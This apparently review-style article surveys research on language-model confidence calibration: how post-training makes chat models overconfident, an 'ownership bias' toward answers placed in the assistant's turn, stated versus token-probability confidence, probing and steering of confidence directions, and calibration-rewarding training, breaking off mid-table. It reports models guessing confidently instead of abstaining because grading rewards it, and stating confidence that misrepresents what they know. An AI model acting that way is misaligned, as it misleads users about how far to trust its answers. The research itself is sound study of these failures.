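Only one option in four is correct, so a model that claimed 100% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The smaller Gemma chat model's stated percentages came close, with an ECE of 0.71.

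All six base models also did worse on stated percentages than on P(True). For the larger Gemma base model, the ECE was 0.04 by P(True) and 0.52 by percentage. The gap averaged 0.30 in the base models and 0.32 in the chat models with the answer in the assistant's message. Post-training made both readings worse but barely changed the gap between them. The assistant persona can't be the only cause of poorly calibrated stated confidence, since models without post-training have the same problem. However, the base models had no worked examples of how to state a percentage, and examples might have helped them.

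The template's effect was less consistent here than with letter probabilities. Adding it lowered the P(True) error of both Qwen3 models and the smaller Llama, but the average error over all six pairs rose slightly.

### Whose answer it appears to be

The last two rows of the table differ in who seems to have given the answer. When the answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's, average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points when measured by P(True), 18 by stated percentage and 27 by phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They also found it on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, and in GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI.

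Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a language model has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from text that someone else supplied. A chat template provides one by marking the speaker of each message. In the MMLU test these labels were often false, because the researchers put all four options into the assistant's messages in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The bias therefore depends on how the conversation presents the answer, whether or not the model chose it.

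Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would predict the opposite result, with the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the network treats an answer's presence in the assistant's message as a sign that the assistant was confident in it. The wording may also contribute. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the speaker and the wording changed together.

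The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message in a new conversation and ask for the model's confidence there. This requires no training or access to the parameters. With this method, the average error on the phrase scale was lower than that of the base models, but the P(True) error was still about twice theirs.

Part of this improvement may come from lower confidence. Three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and a model's confidence in the four options of a question added up to well over 100% on average, so lowering every figure would have reduced the error. The Brier score provides a check, since stating 25% for every option would give an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's message, the chat models averaged 0.181 by phrase, 0.208 by P(True) and 0.352 by percentage. Of these, only the phrases beat the constant 25%, and only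 slightly, although the two Qwen3 models did far better, at about 0.06. The base models averaged 0.163 by P(True).

### Why post-training favours certainty

Much of post-training rewards a model for correct answers without considering the probability it gave them. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model's top answer is right 60% of the time and its only alternative is right the other 40%. If the model gives the top answer with probability q, its expected reward, at one point per correct answer, is

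0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

A calibrated model, with q at 0.6, gets a reward of 0.52 for correctness. That reward is highest at q = 1, where it is 0.60, whereas the logarithmic penalty of next-token training is lowest at q = 0.6. Raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the reward by as much as raising it from 0.60 to 0.61.

In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which stops q short of 1. Let p be the starting model's calibrated probability for the top answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty, in its usual form (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model). The best value of q then satisfies

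q ÷ (1 − q) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × exp[(2p − 1) ÷ β].

With β at one third, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.73, and 0.90 becomes 0.99. The model is overconfident in both cases, but it still gives the higher probability to the answer that is more likely to be right. A reward can also include calibration explicitly, as in *CALIBER* (2026), which adds a squared-error term for the model's stated confidence.

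A bias in the reward model can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A chat model trained on these scores learns to sound confident.

Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability on the favoured answer and neglects alternatives that may also be correct. As with the reward for correctness, if 60% of raters prefer one reply to another, a model can get the highest reward by always producing the more popular one. Its probabilities then no longer reflect the 40% who disagreed.

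*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. In the paper's example, a model that always guesses outscores a similar model that signals its uncertainty correctly, so developers who train for high scores will favour guessing.

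This grading explains why an assistant answers when it should abstain, even if its token probabilities aren't overconfident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests that the probability was still spread over many dates, but a user who asked once would have seen only one answer that looked certain.

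In one test of Olmo2 (7B), a fully open model, calibration worsened at each stage of post-training. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested its published checkpoints on TriviaQA, using the average token probability of a reply as its confidence. The ECE was higher after supervised fine-tuning (0.163) than in the base model, and it rose to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise found that confidence rises during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematical problems, and that existing overconfidence gets worse.

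The result for supervised fine-tuning is harder to explain by rewards, since this stage uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a supervised model stayed better calibrated than its DPO version. The results may differ partly because confidence was measured differently. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, whereas the average probability over all the tokens of a reply also rises when fine-tuning makes the phrasing more predictable. Olmo2's token probabilities became worse calibrated over the three stages, but the calibration of its stated confidence improved, with ECE falling from 0.300 to 0.205.

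Tan and colleagues list other suspected causes from earlier work, including overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, and the loss of features the network learned in pretraining. They regard the mechanism as an open question.

### Whether the information is lost or only rescaled

If post-training only exaggerates the base model's probabilities, a suitable correction should reverse it. The simplest correction is to increase the temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 become 0.83 and 0.17. The order of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with less confidence.

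Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired their RLHF model's calibration on three different evaluations. The reward calculation shows how one temperature could correct different probabilities. In that example, training moved 0.60 to 0.73 and 0.90 to 0.99, and a temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 0.60 and 0.86. The correction is good in the middle of the range and slightly too strong near the top. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

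Later work shows that a good temperature for one set of questions may be wrong for another. Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures to correctness labels for three chat models. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.173 to 0.023. But on average, a temperature gave this model an ECE 0.089 higher on other datasets than on the one used to fit it. Fitting had partly matched the model's average confidence to its accuracy on the original questions, and accuracy differs between datasets.

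The base model's probabilities can replace correctness labels when choosing a temperature to calibrate the chat model. In *Your Pre-trained LLM Is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Beier Luo and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They fit it only on questions where the two models choose the same answer, because when they disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. In Tan and colleagues' tests on MMLU, this method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5 (7B) from 0.257 to 0.070.

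Tan and colleagues use the base model more directly. The chat model writes a reply, then the base model reads the question and reply and assigns each token a probability. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. Across three models and five datasets, this lowered the average ECE from 0.370 to 0.164, but the ECE remained between 0.23 and 0.32 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

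Tan and colleagues also tested whether the chat model's own hidden states contain the information needed for this correction. They recorded both models' final-layer hidden states for the same questions and replies, and fitted a linear map from the chat model's states to the base model's. They then passed the mapped states through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities. The average ECE was 0.186, nearly as low as with the base model itself. The map is the same for every question, so any information that distinguishes one question from another must come from the chat model's hidden states. They conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training".

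For Llama 3.1 (8B) on TriviaQA, the chat model's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.170 after the temperature correction, and the base model's had a score of 0.172. When two sets of confidences for the same answers are both nearly calibrated, a difference in Brier score mostly reflects how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The similar scores are therefore some evidence that the chat model's probabilities were about as informative as the base model's, so here post-training seems only to have changed their scale.

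The same model's results are less favourable on MMLU. After Beier Luo and colleagues' correction, the chat model's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.180, compared with 0.147 for the base model and 0.150 for the mapped hidden states. All three had an ECE below 0.05. Some information about correctness was apparently missing from the chat model's probabilities but still present in its hidden states. Olmo2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but for Qwen2.5 the mapped states did slightly worse than the corrected probabilities.

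Extreme confidence can also give right and wrong answers the same score. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial chat model, had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.7% for the larger GPT-4o. Recalibration worked well for GPT-4o, bringing its ECE to at most 0.048 on every benchmark. But a correction that uses only the raw score must give every answer at 1.0 the same new confidence. It can lower that confidence to the answers' average accuracy, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

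Rewording a question may recover some of the uncertainty missing from a chat model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. The base model was already well calibrated on a single wording, and pooling its answers over several wordings improved its calibration little. A chat model can look certain when asked a question one way and give a different answer when the question is reworded.

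A direct test of ranking would compute AUROC for a base model and its chat version on the same set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Tan et al. measured ECE and Brier scores instead. Tan et al. found that answers above a fixed confidence threshold were more accurate with the mapped hidden states than with the chat model's own probabilities, at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. But fewer answers pass a given threshold when confidence scores are lower, so lower scores can produce this result without ranking the answers any better.

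## Asking the model how confident it is

Many commercial chat models don't release token probabilities, so a user who wants to know how far to trust an answer has to ask the model. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the percentages models stated were much worse calibrated than P(True). Other researchers, using different models and prompts, have found the stated percentages better calibrated.

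### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a percentage confidence in the same reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared it with several alternatives on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The table gives the calibration errors for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Tian and colleagues define ECE with squared differences, so these figures are on a different scale from the ECEs in other papers.

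| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Percentage, in the same reply as the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Percentage, in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Percentage, in a second message after written reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses with a probability for each | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
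| Phrase, with values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, with values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Tian and colleagues also prompted for four guesses and took the one with the highest probability as the answer. This reduced the error on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065. Asking for several guesses is an idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The ranking of the answers hardly improved. The average accuracy as the least confident answers are removed, which measures that ranking, rose from 0.744 to 0.763.

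A scale of phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely" needs a number for each phrase. Tian and colleagues took the numbers either from a survey of 123 people or from the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. The numbers based on the model's accuracy gave lower errors because they correct overconfidence directly, but they require questions with known answers.

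In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also tried prompts meant for reasoning problems. With one, the model states its confidence in each step and these figures are multiplied, so five steps at 95% give 77% for the whole solution. Another method samples several answers with stated confidences, adds up the percentages for one answer, and divides by the total over all samples. If a model answers "12" twice, at 90% and 80%, and "15" once, at 80%, then "12" gets a confidence of 170 ÷ 250, or 68%, although the model never stated a figure below 80%.

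The form of an answer also affects how much confidence a model reports in it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, wrote answers into the replies of five open-weight chat models and let the models add only the probability. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 percentage points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of these pairs they gave the wrong answer more. They also gave their own wrong answers about 4 points more than other models' wrong answers, even though the prompt didn't attribute the answers to anyone.

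### Why the early studies disagreed

In the first of the well-known studies, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's answer and GPT-3's percentage accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic.

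On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's stated confidence had a better Brier score than the token probability of its answer (0.220 against 0.374, where lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did worse (0.155 against 0.104). Token probabilities are at a disadvantage on the prime number question because the probability is split among all the primes the model could name, while the stated confidence can be high for any of them.

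Tian and colleagues tested chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without training them further. They found that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities, often with half the error. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.078 using the model's probabilities and 0.024 using its stated confidence.

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing models that included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (70B). Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and accuracy was far lower. Asking the model gave an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance. Methods that use the model's internal information gave 0.605, a gap that Xiong and colleagues describe as narrow.

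These findings are compatible in part because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the models' own probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence on TruthfulQA had an error of 0.350, which was lower than the 0.445 from sampled answers but still very poor.

The tasks also differed. Tian and colleagues used factual questions, most of which have answers of a few words. Xiong and colleagues used arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense reasoning, professional law and business ethics, and found that every method did poorly on questions that required professional knowledge. Some models were also worse at stating confidence than others. On SciQ, Claude 1's error was higher when it stated a percentage (0.265) than when its confidence was estimated from sampled answers (0.216).

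Tian and colleagues' baseline may have made asking the model for its confidence look better than it was. They couldn't read the commercial models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten sampled answers. Sampling 20 answers made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5. But for the Claude models, they kept a default setting that samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%. This setting removes unlikely answers, so the sampled confidence can exceed the model's actual probability for an answer.

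The choice of measure matters most for Llama 2 (70B). On TriviaQA, asking the model for a percentage reduced its calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071, but its ranking score worsened from 0.865 to 0.793. The stated percentages were closer to the model's accuracy overall but worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Token probabilities also depend on the prompt

Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on the prompt used to measure token probability. They had five chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answer questions from all four of their datasets. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and measured the average token probability of those answers after different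 prompts.

Token probabilities computed after the plain question had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When they were computed after the prompt that had produced the answers, their AUROC was 0.757. The choice of prompt therefore changes which method appears to rank answers better.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. When the prompt included such an instruction but didn't ask for a probability, the AUROC of the token probabilities was already about 0.72. A likely reason is that a chat model normally answers a plain question with a sentence, so a bare "Canberra" gets a low probability even when the model is very likely to name that city in its sentence. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since the plain prompt there already asked for a single letter and changing the prompt never reversed which score ranked answers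 better.

The token probabilities were better calibrated on average than stated confidence, with an ECE of about 0.31 after either prompt, compared with 0.433. But the average token probability was 0.149 after the plain question, mostly below the models' accuracy, while it was 0.732 after the original prompt, always above their accuracy.

The advantage Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence therefore did not appear in these smaller open-weight models. Kim and Kang found the same sensitivity to the prompt in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't test commercial models or models that reason before answering. They recommend reading token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer when deciding whether to give that answer to a user.

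### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence may be poor because the network has no information about its own accuracy, or because the percentage it gives doesn't reflect the information it has. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that the information is present. They studied base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B) on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems.

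Miao and Ungar used three prompts. The accuracy prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. The confidence prompt asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to solve the problem, without solving it. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and then the solution. They took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

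The researchers measured accuracy by having the model attempt each question 50 times and recording how often it was right. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict this success rate from the accuracy prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. On test questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. Probes trained on the confidence prompt to predict the model's stated rating explained up to 85% of the variance in that rating.

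A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the network represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

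A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The two probes also came from different prompts. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stricter test on matched hidden states, in which they found ten directions for each property and removed them. The two kinds of information overlapped a little, since the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions, depending on the layer.

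Miao and Ungar computed a direction for stated confidence by subtracting the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and computed a direction for accuracy in the same way. Under the confidence prompt, the two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When the prompt combined the two tasks, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the direction of higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy.

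Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest, without testing it, that the network treats signs of effort on hard problems as signs of confidence. The name may be misleading because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the hidden states before the model wrote either. The reversal appeared without any written reasoning, so it must have come from the request to solve the problem.

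The correlation of 0.80, the near-perpendicular directions and the reversal all come from the base version of Qwen2.5, although according to the paper's abstract the pattern holds across three models and four datasets. Base models haven't been post-trained, so post-training can't explain the separation in Qwen2.5 or the poorly calibrated percentages from the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

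Miao and Ungar tested in all three model families whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes. They added instructions to the confidence prompt to be more or less confident. For each question, they subtracted the hidden states that led to ratings below 25 from those that led to ratings above 75, and averaged the differences into one vector. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its hidden states as it wrote. On MATH, steering moved Mistral's average rating from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the multiple.

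A vector made only from MATH questions also worked on the other datasets, though for Qwen2.5 it moved the ratings by only about 10 points in total. Vectors from the base models also worked in the chat models, so the direction for stated confidence is still usable after post-training. In the chat version of Llama, steering lowered the average rating from 88% to 11%. However, the high and low ratings came from different notes, so the vector may partly represent following an instruction about confidence. It isn't clear how much this affects ordinary ratings.

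Miao and Ungar combined the probe with steering. For each MATH question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and they steered the model by the amount that would make it state this estimate on average. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5. Since the information in these ratings comes from the probe, a program could show the user the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model.

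### Where a chat model stores its confidence

Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence before attempting a problem, but users usually ask about an answer the model has already given. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this second case in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 (27B), a chat model from Google. They examined whether the model computes its confidence only when asked or has already done so by the end of its answer.

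The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and instructions to choose a confidence category, in that order. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the instructions after it. If that hidden state contains the confidence the model later reports, the network must have computed it without being asked.

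In the most direct experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state at the line break after an answer the model had given low confidence, and inserted it at the same place after an answer the model had given high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two high-confidence answers, or two low-confidence ones, had much less effect, so the hidden state carried information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

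In another experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages removed the information about the answer, and the confidence rating dropped to the lowest category. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break brought back part of the original confidence, while restoring the token after it had no effect.

The researchers then blocked the final token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more often than a control did. When they instead blocked it from drawing directly on the line break, the rating changed in up to 21% of cases, but only with a very short prompt. They suspect that in the full prompt, the information also travels through the more than one hundred tokens between the line break and the rating.

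Gemma's stated confidence reflected more than its token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Steering the network at the point where it chooses the first token of the answer did not change the confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates its answer in a computation separate from the one that produces it.

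The stated confidence from this separate evaluation predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. A hidden state also contains thousands of numbers, so it could explain more of the variation in the ratings than six summary measures could.

The main pattern held for Qwen2.5 (7B), for mathematics and MMLU questions, and mostly for Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers. Gemma's ratings were informative about correctness (AUROC 0.71), so the near-complete separation Miao and Ungar found doesn't seem to apply to every model and prompt. Their base model rated problems before answering them, while Gemma had an answer to evaluate.

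### Training models to state calibrated confidence

RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibration as well as correctness, gives a reply the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. If the model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, stating 60% costs it 0.24 on average and stating 95% costs 0.36. The reward is therefore highest when stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

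In such training, the model learns only from the confidences it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open-weight models gave confidences below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that the training signal for any confidence value shrinks in proportion to how often the model states it. A model that says 95% almost every time can therefore rarely learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward.

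Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and every attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). On a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which average 60% over all attempts. The researchers select equal numbers of attempts for each target value so that training covers the whole range. Training uses the confidence targets from every attempt, but the reasoning only from correct ones.

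Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 (8B) on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others covering factual questions, reading and general reasoning.

| Further training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
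| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The researchers repeated the comparison with four other calibration rewards, and adding CalibSFT improved both measures with each, in mathematics and elsewhere. They ran all the competing methods themselves. In explaining why rewards alone fall short, they seem to understate how much rewards improve ranking. They report that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, but on the mathematical benchmarks it was 0.105 higher afterwards than in the original model.

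The best ECE outside mathematics was 0.173, which is still a large error. After RLCR alone, the stated confidence also varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one mathematical benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

### Whether training adds the information

Researchers describe this kind of training in two ways. *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (2024) treats expressing confidence as an ability that models must acquire through explicit training. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had relevant information about its answers and that training taught it to put this information into words.

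A fall in ECE can't settle the question, because a model can achieve it by stating lower confidence on every answer. CalibSFT's results outside mathematics look much like this. ECE fell by almost half, but AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612, so the new percentages separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the old ones. A rise in AUROC is more informative, because it means the trained model's statements contain information that the original statements lacked.

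Lin and colleagues offer evidence that GPT-3 had this information before fine-tuning. With 50 examples in the prompt instead, its stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. They considered 50 examples too few to teach new features that would work on other kinds of arithmetic. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a version of GPT-3 produced for each question and answer. On multiplication and division, the probe had a Brier score of 0.140, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.127 in the same comparison.

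A model could also learn simple rules, such as stating low confidence when the numbers are long. Lin and colleagues fitted a predictor that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 0.177 on multiplication and division, clearly worse than the fine-tuned model. But on the questions with many correct answers, it did almost as well as the fine-tuned model, scoring 0.297 against 0.290. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that had received other fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about the original network.

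The answer is less clear for the newer reward methods, because training changed more than how the model reports a fixed internal estimate. Reinforcement learning changed Qwen3's answers as well as its confidence, raising its accuracy in mathematics from 59% to 65% with RLCR, so the AUROC figures before and after training describe different sets of answers. Wang and colleagues also report that CalibSFT improved the calibration of confidence read from token probabilities.

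Confidence training may give a model new information about whether its answers are right, or it may only teach the model to state information it already had. Telling these apart would require training a probe on the original model's hidden states and comparing it with the trained model's stated confidence on the same answers. If the probe ranked the answers as well as the stated confidence did, the training need not have added any information. Miao and Ungar's probe can predict a base model's success on a problem from its hidden states before any confidence training, although a probe may respond to how hard a problem looks instead of whether a particular answer is true. They didn't compare the probe with a model trained to state its confidence, and Wang and colleagues compared trained models but didn't include a probe on the original model.

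## Comparing direct questions with text completion

Researchers can test whether a model can report the information its predictions contain. They check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right continuation of a text than to wrong ones, then ask it the corresponding question. If the model favours the right continuation but answers the question incorrectly, the network had the information and the question didn't elicit it.

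### Judging sentences and predicting them

Linguists apply this test to pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model that has learned the rule should give the first sentence a higher probability. The sentences are otherwise identical, so their length and other words can't explain the difference in probability.

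*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these probabilities with models' answers to questions about the same sentences. One prompt showed both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English. Another showed a single sentence and asked whether it was good English. Hu and Levy measured the probabilities of the possible replies ("1" and "2", or "Yes" and "No"), so both methods used token probabilities and differed only in the task.

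The tests used 735 sentence pairs and covered three Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Comparing sentence probabilities nearly always gave the most accurate results. The few exceptions came from other tasks, such as choosing "arrow" or "interview" to complete "The archer released the", where two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with one of the question prompts.

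The scoring method explains part of the gap when the model judges one sentence at a time. A model that favours "Yes" for every sentence gets only half the answers right, even if it always gives "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. Showing the model both sentences together removes this problem and raised the accuracy of every model that was above chance. Comparing the sentences' probabilities was still generally more accurate.

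Hu and Levy relate the result to the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A model's sentence probabilities would correspond to competence and its answers to performance. On this view, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model lacks the rule, since answering also requires understanding the question and applying the rule to a quoted sentence. Worked examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Hu and Levy didn't include any.

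### Whether the answers draw on the model's own probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when judged by sentence probabilities, as in the earlier study, but larger models did better when asked directly. The advantage of using probabilities therefore depends on model size, at least for grammar.

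The two methods also disagreed about which pairs were hard. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, if two methods were each right on 85% of pairs, they would agree on about 75% of pairs by chance, and on only 81% with a kappa of 0.25.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence to the other, first by probability and then by its answers to questions. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict another model's. But similar models tend to agree, so the comparison needs a second model almost identical to the first. The researchers compared such pairs, including OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers used to start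 training.

A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. The same was true when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which had no correct answer for models to agree on. They conclude that models' answers about grammar reflect real knowledge, but that this knowledge is distinct from the knowledge behind their sentence probabilities.

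The correlations between answers and probabilities in the grammar test never exceeded 0.25, so any advantage a model had in predicting itself would have been hard to detect. The researchers also note that a null result can't rule out introspection in other settings, such as larger commercial models. Still, the finding is evidence against the simple view that the assistant persona reads the predictor's probabilities and reports them badly. A model may answer a question about a sentence using a different computation from the one it uses to predict the sentence.

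### Facts in their original context

Facts are harder to test than grammar because a wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such cases from those in which the model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than four million responses from 13 Google and OpenAI models.

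One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded such a fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. A chat model may continue the text sensibly without stating the fact, so a second version keeps the context but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The contexts have a median length of 100 words and don't contain the answer.

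To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers ask it four questions without giving it the context. Two are forward questions, which follow the order of the source text. For example, they ask in two wordings where Oasis played their first gig. The other two are reverse questions, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The model answers each item eight times at temperature 1, and another language model grades the replies. The model succeeds on an item if more than half of its gradable replies are right. It counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on at least one of the two items with context, and as knowing the fact if it succeeds on all four questions. The researchers test knowledge with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model generates before its answer. They test encoding only without thinking, so that a model can't work out a fact it hasn't stored.

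The table gives results for seven of the models as percentages of all facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
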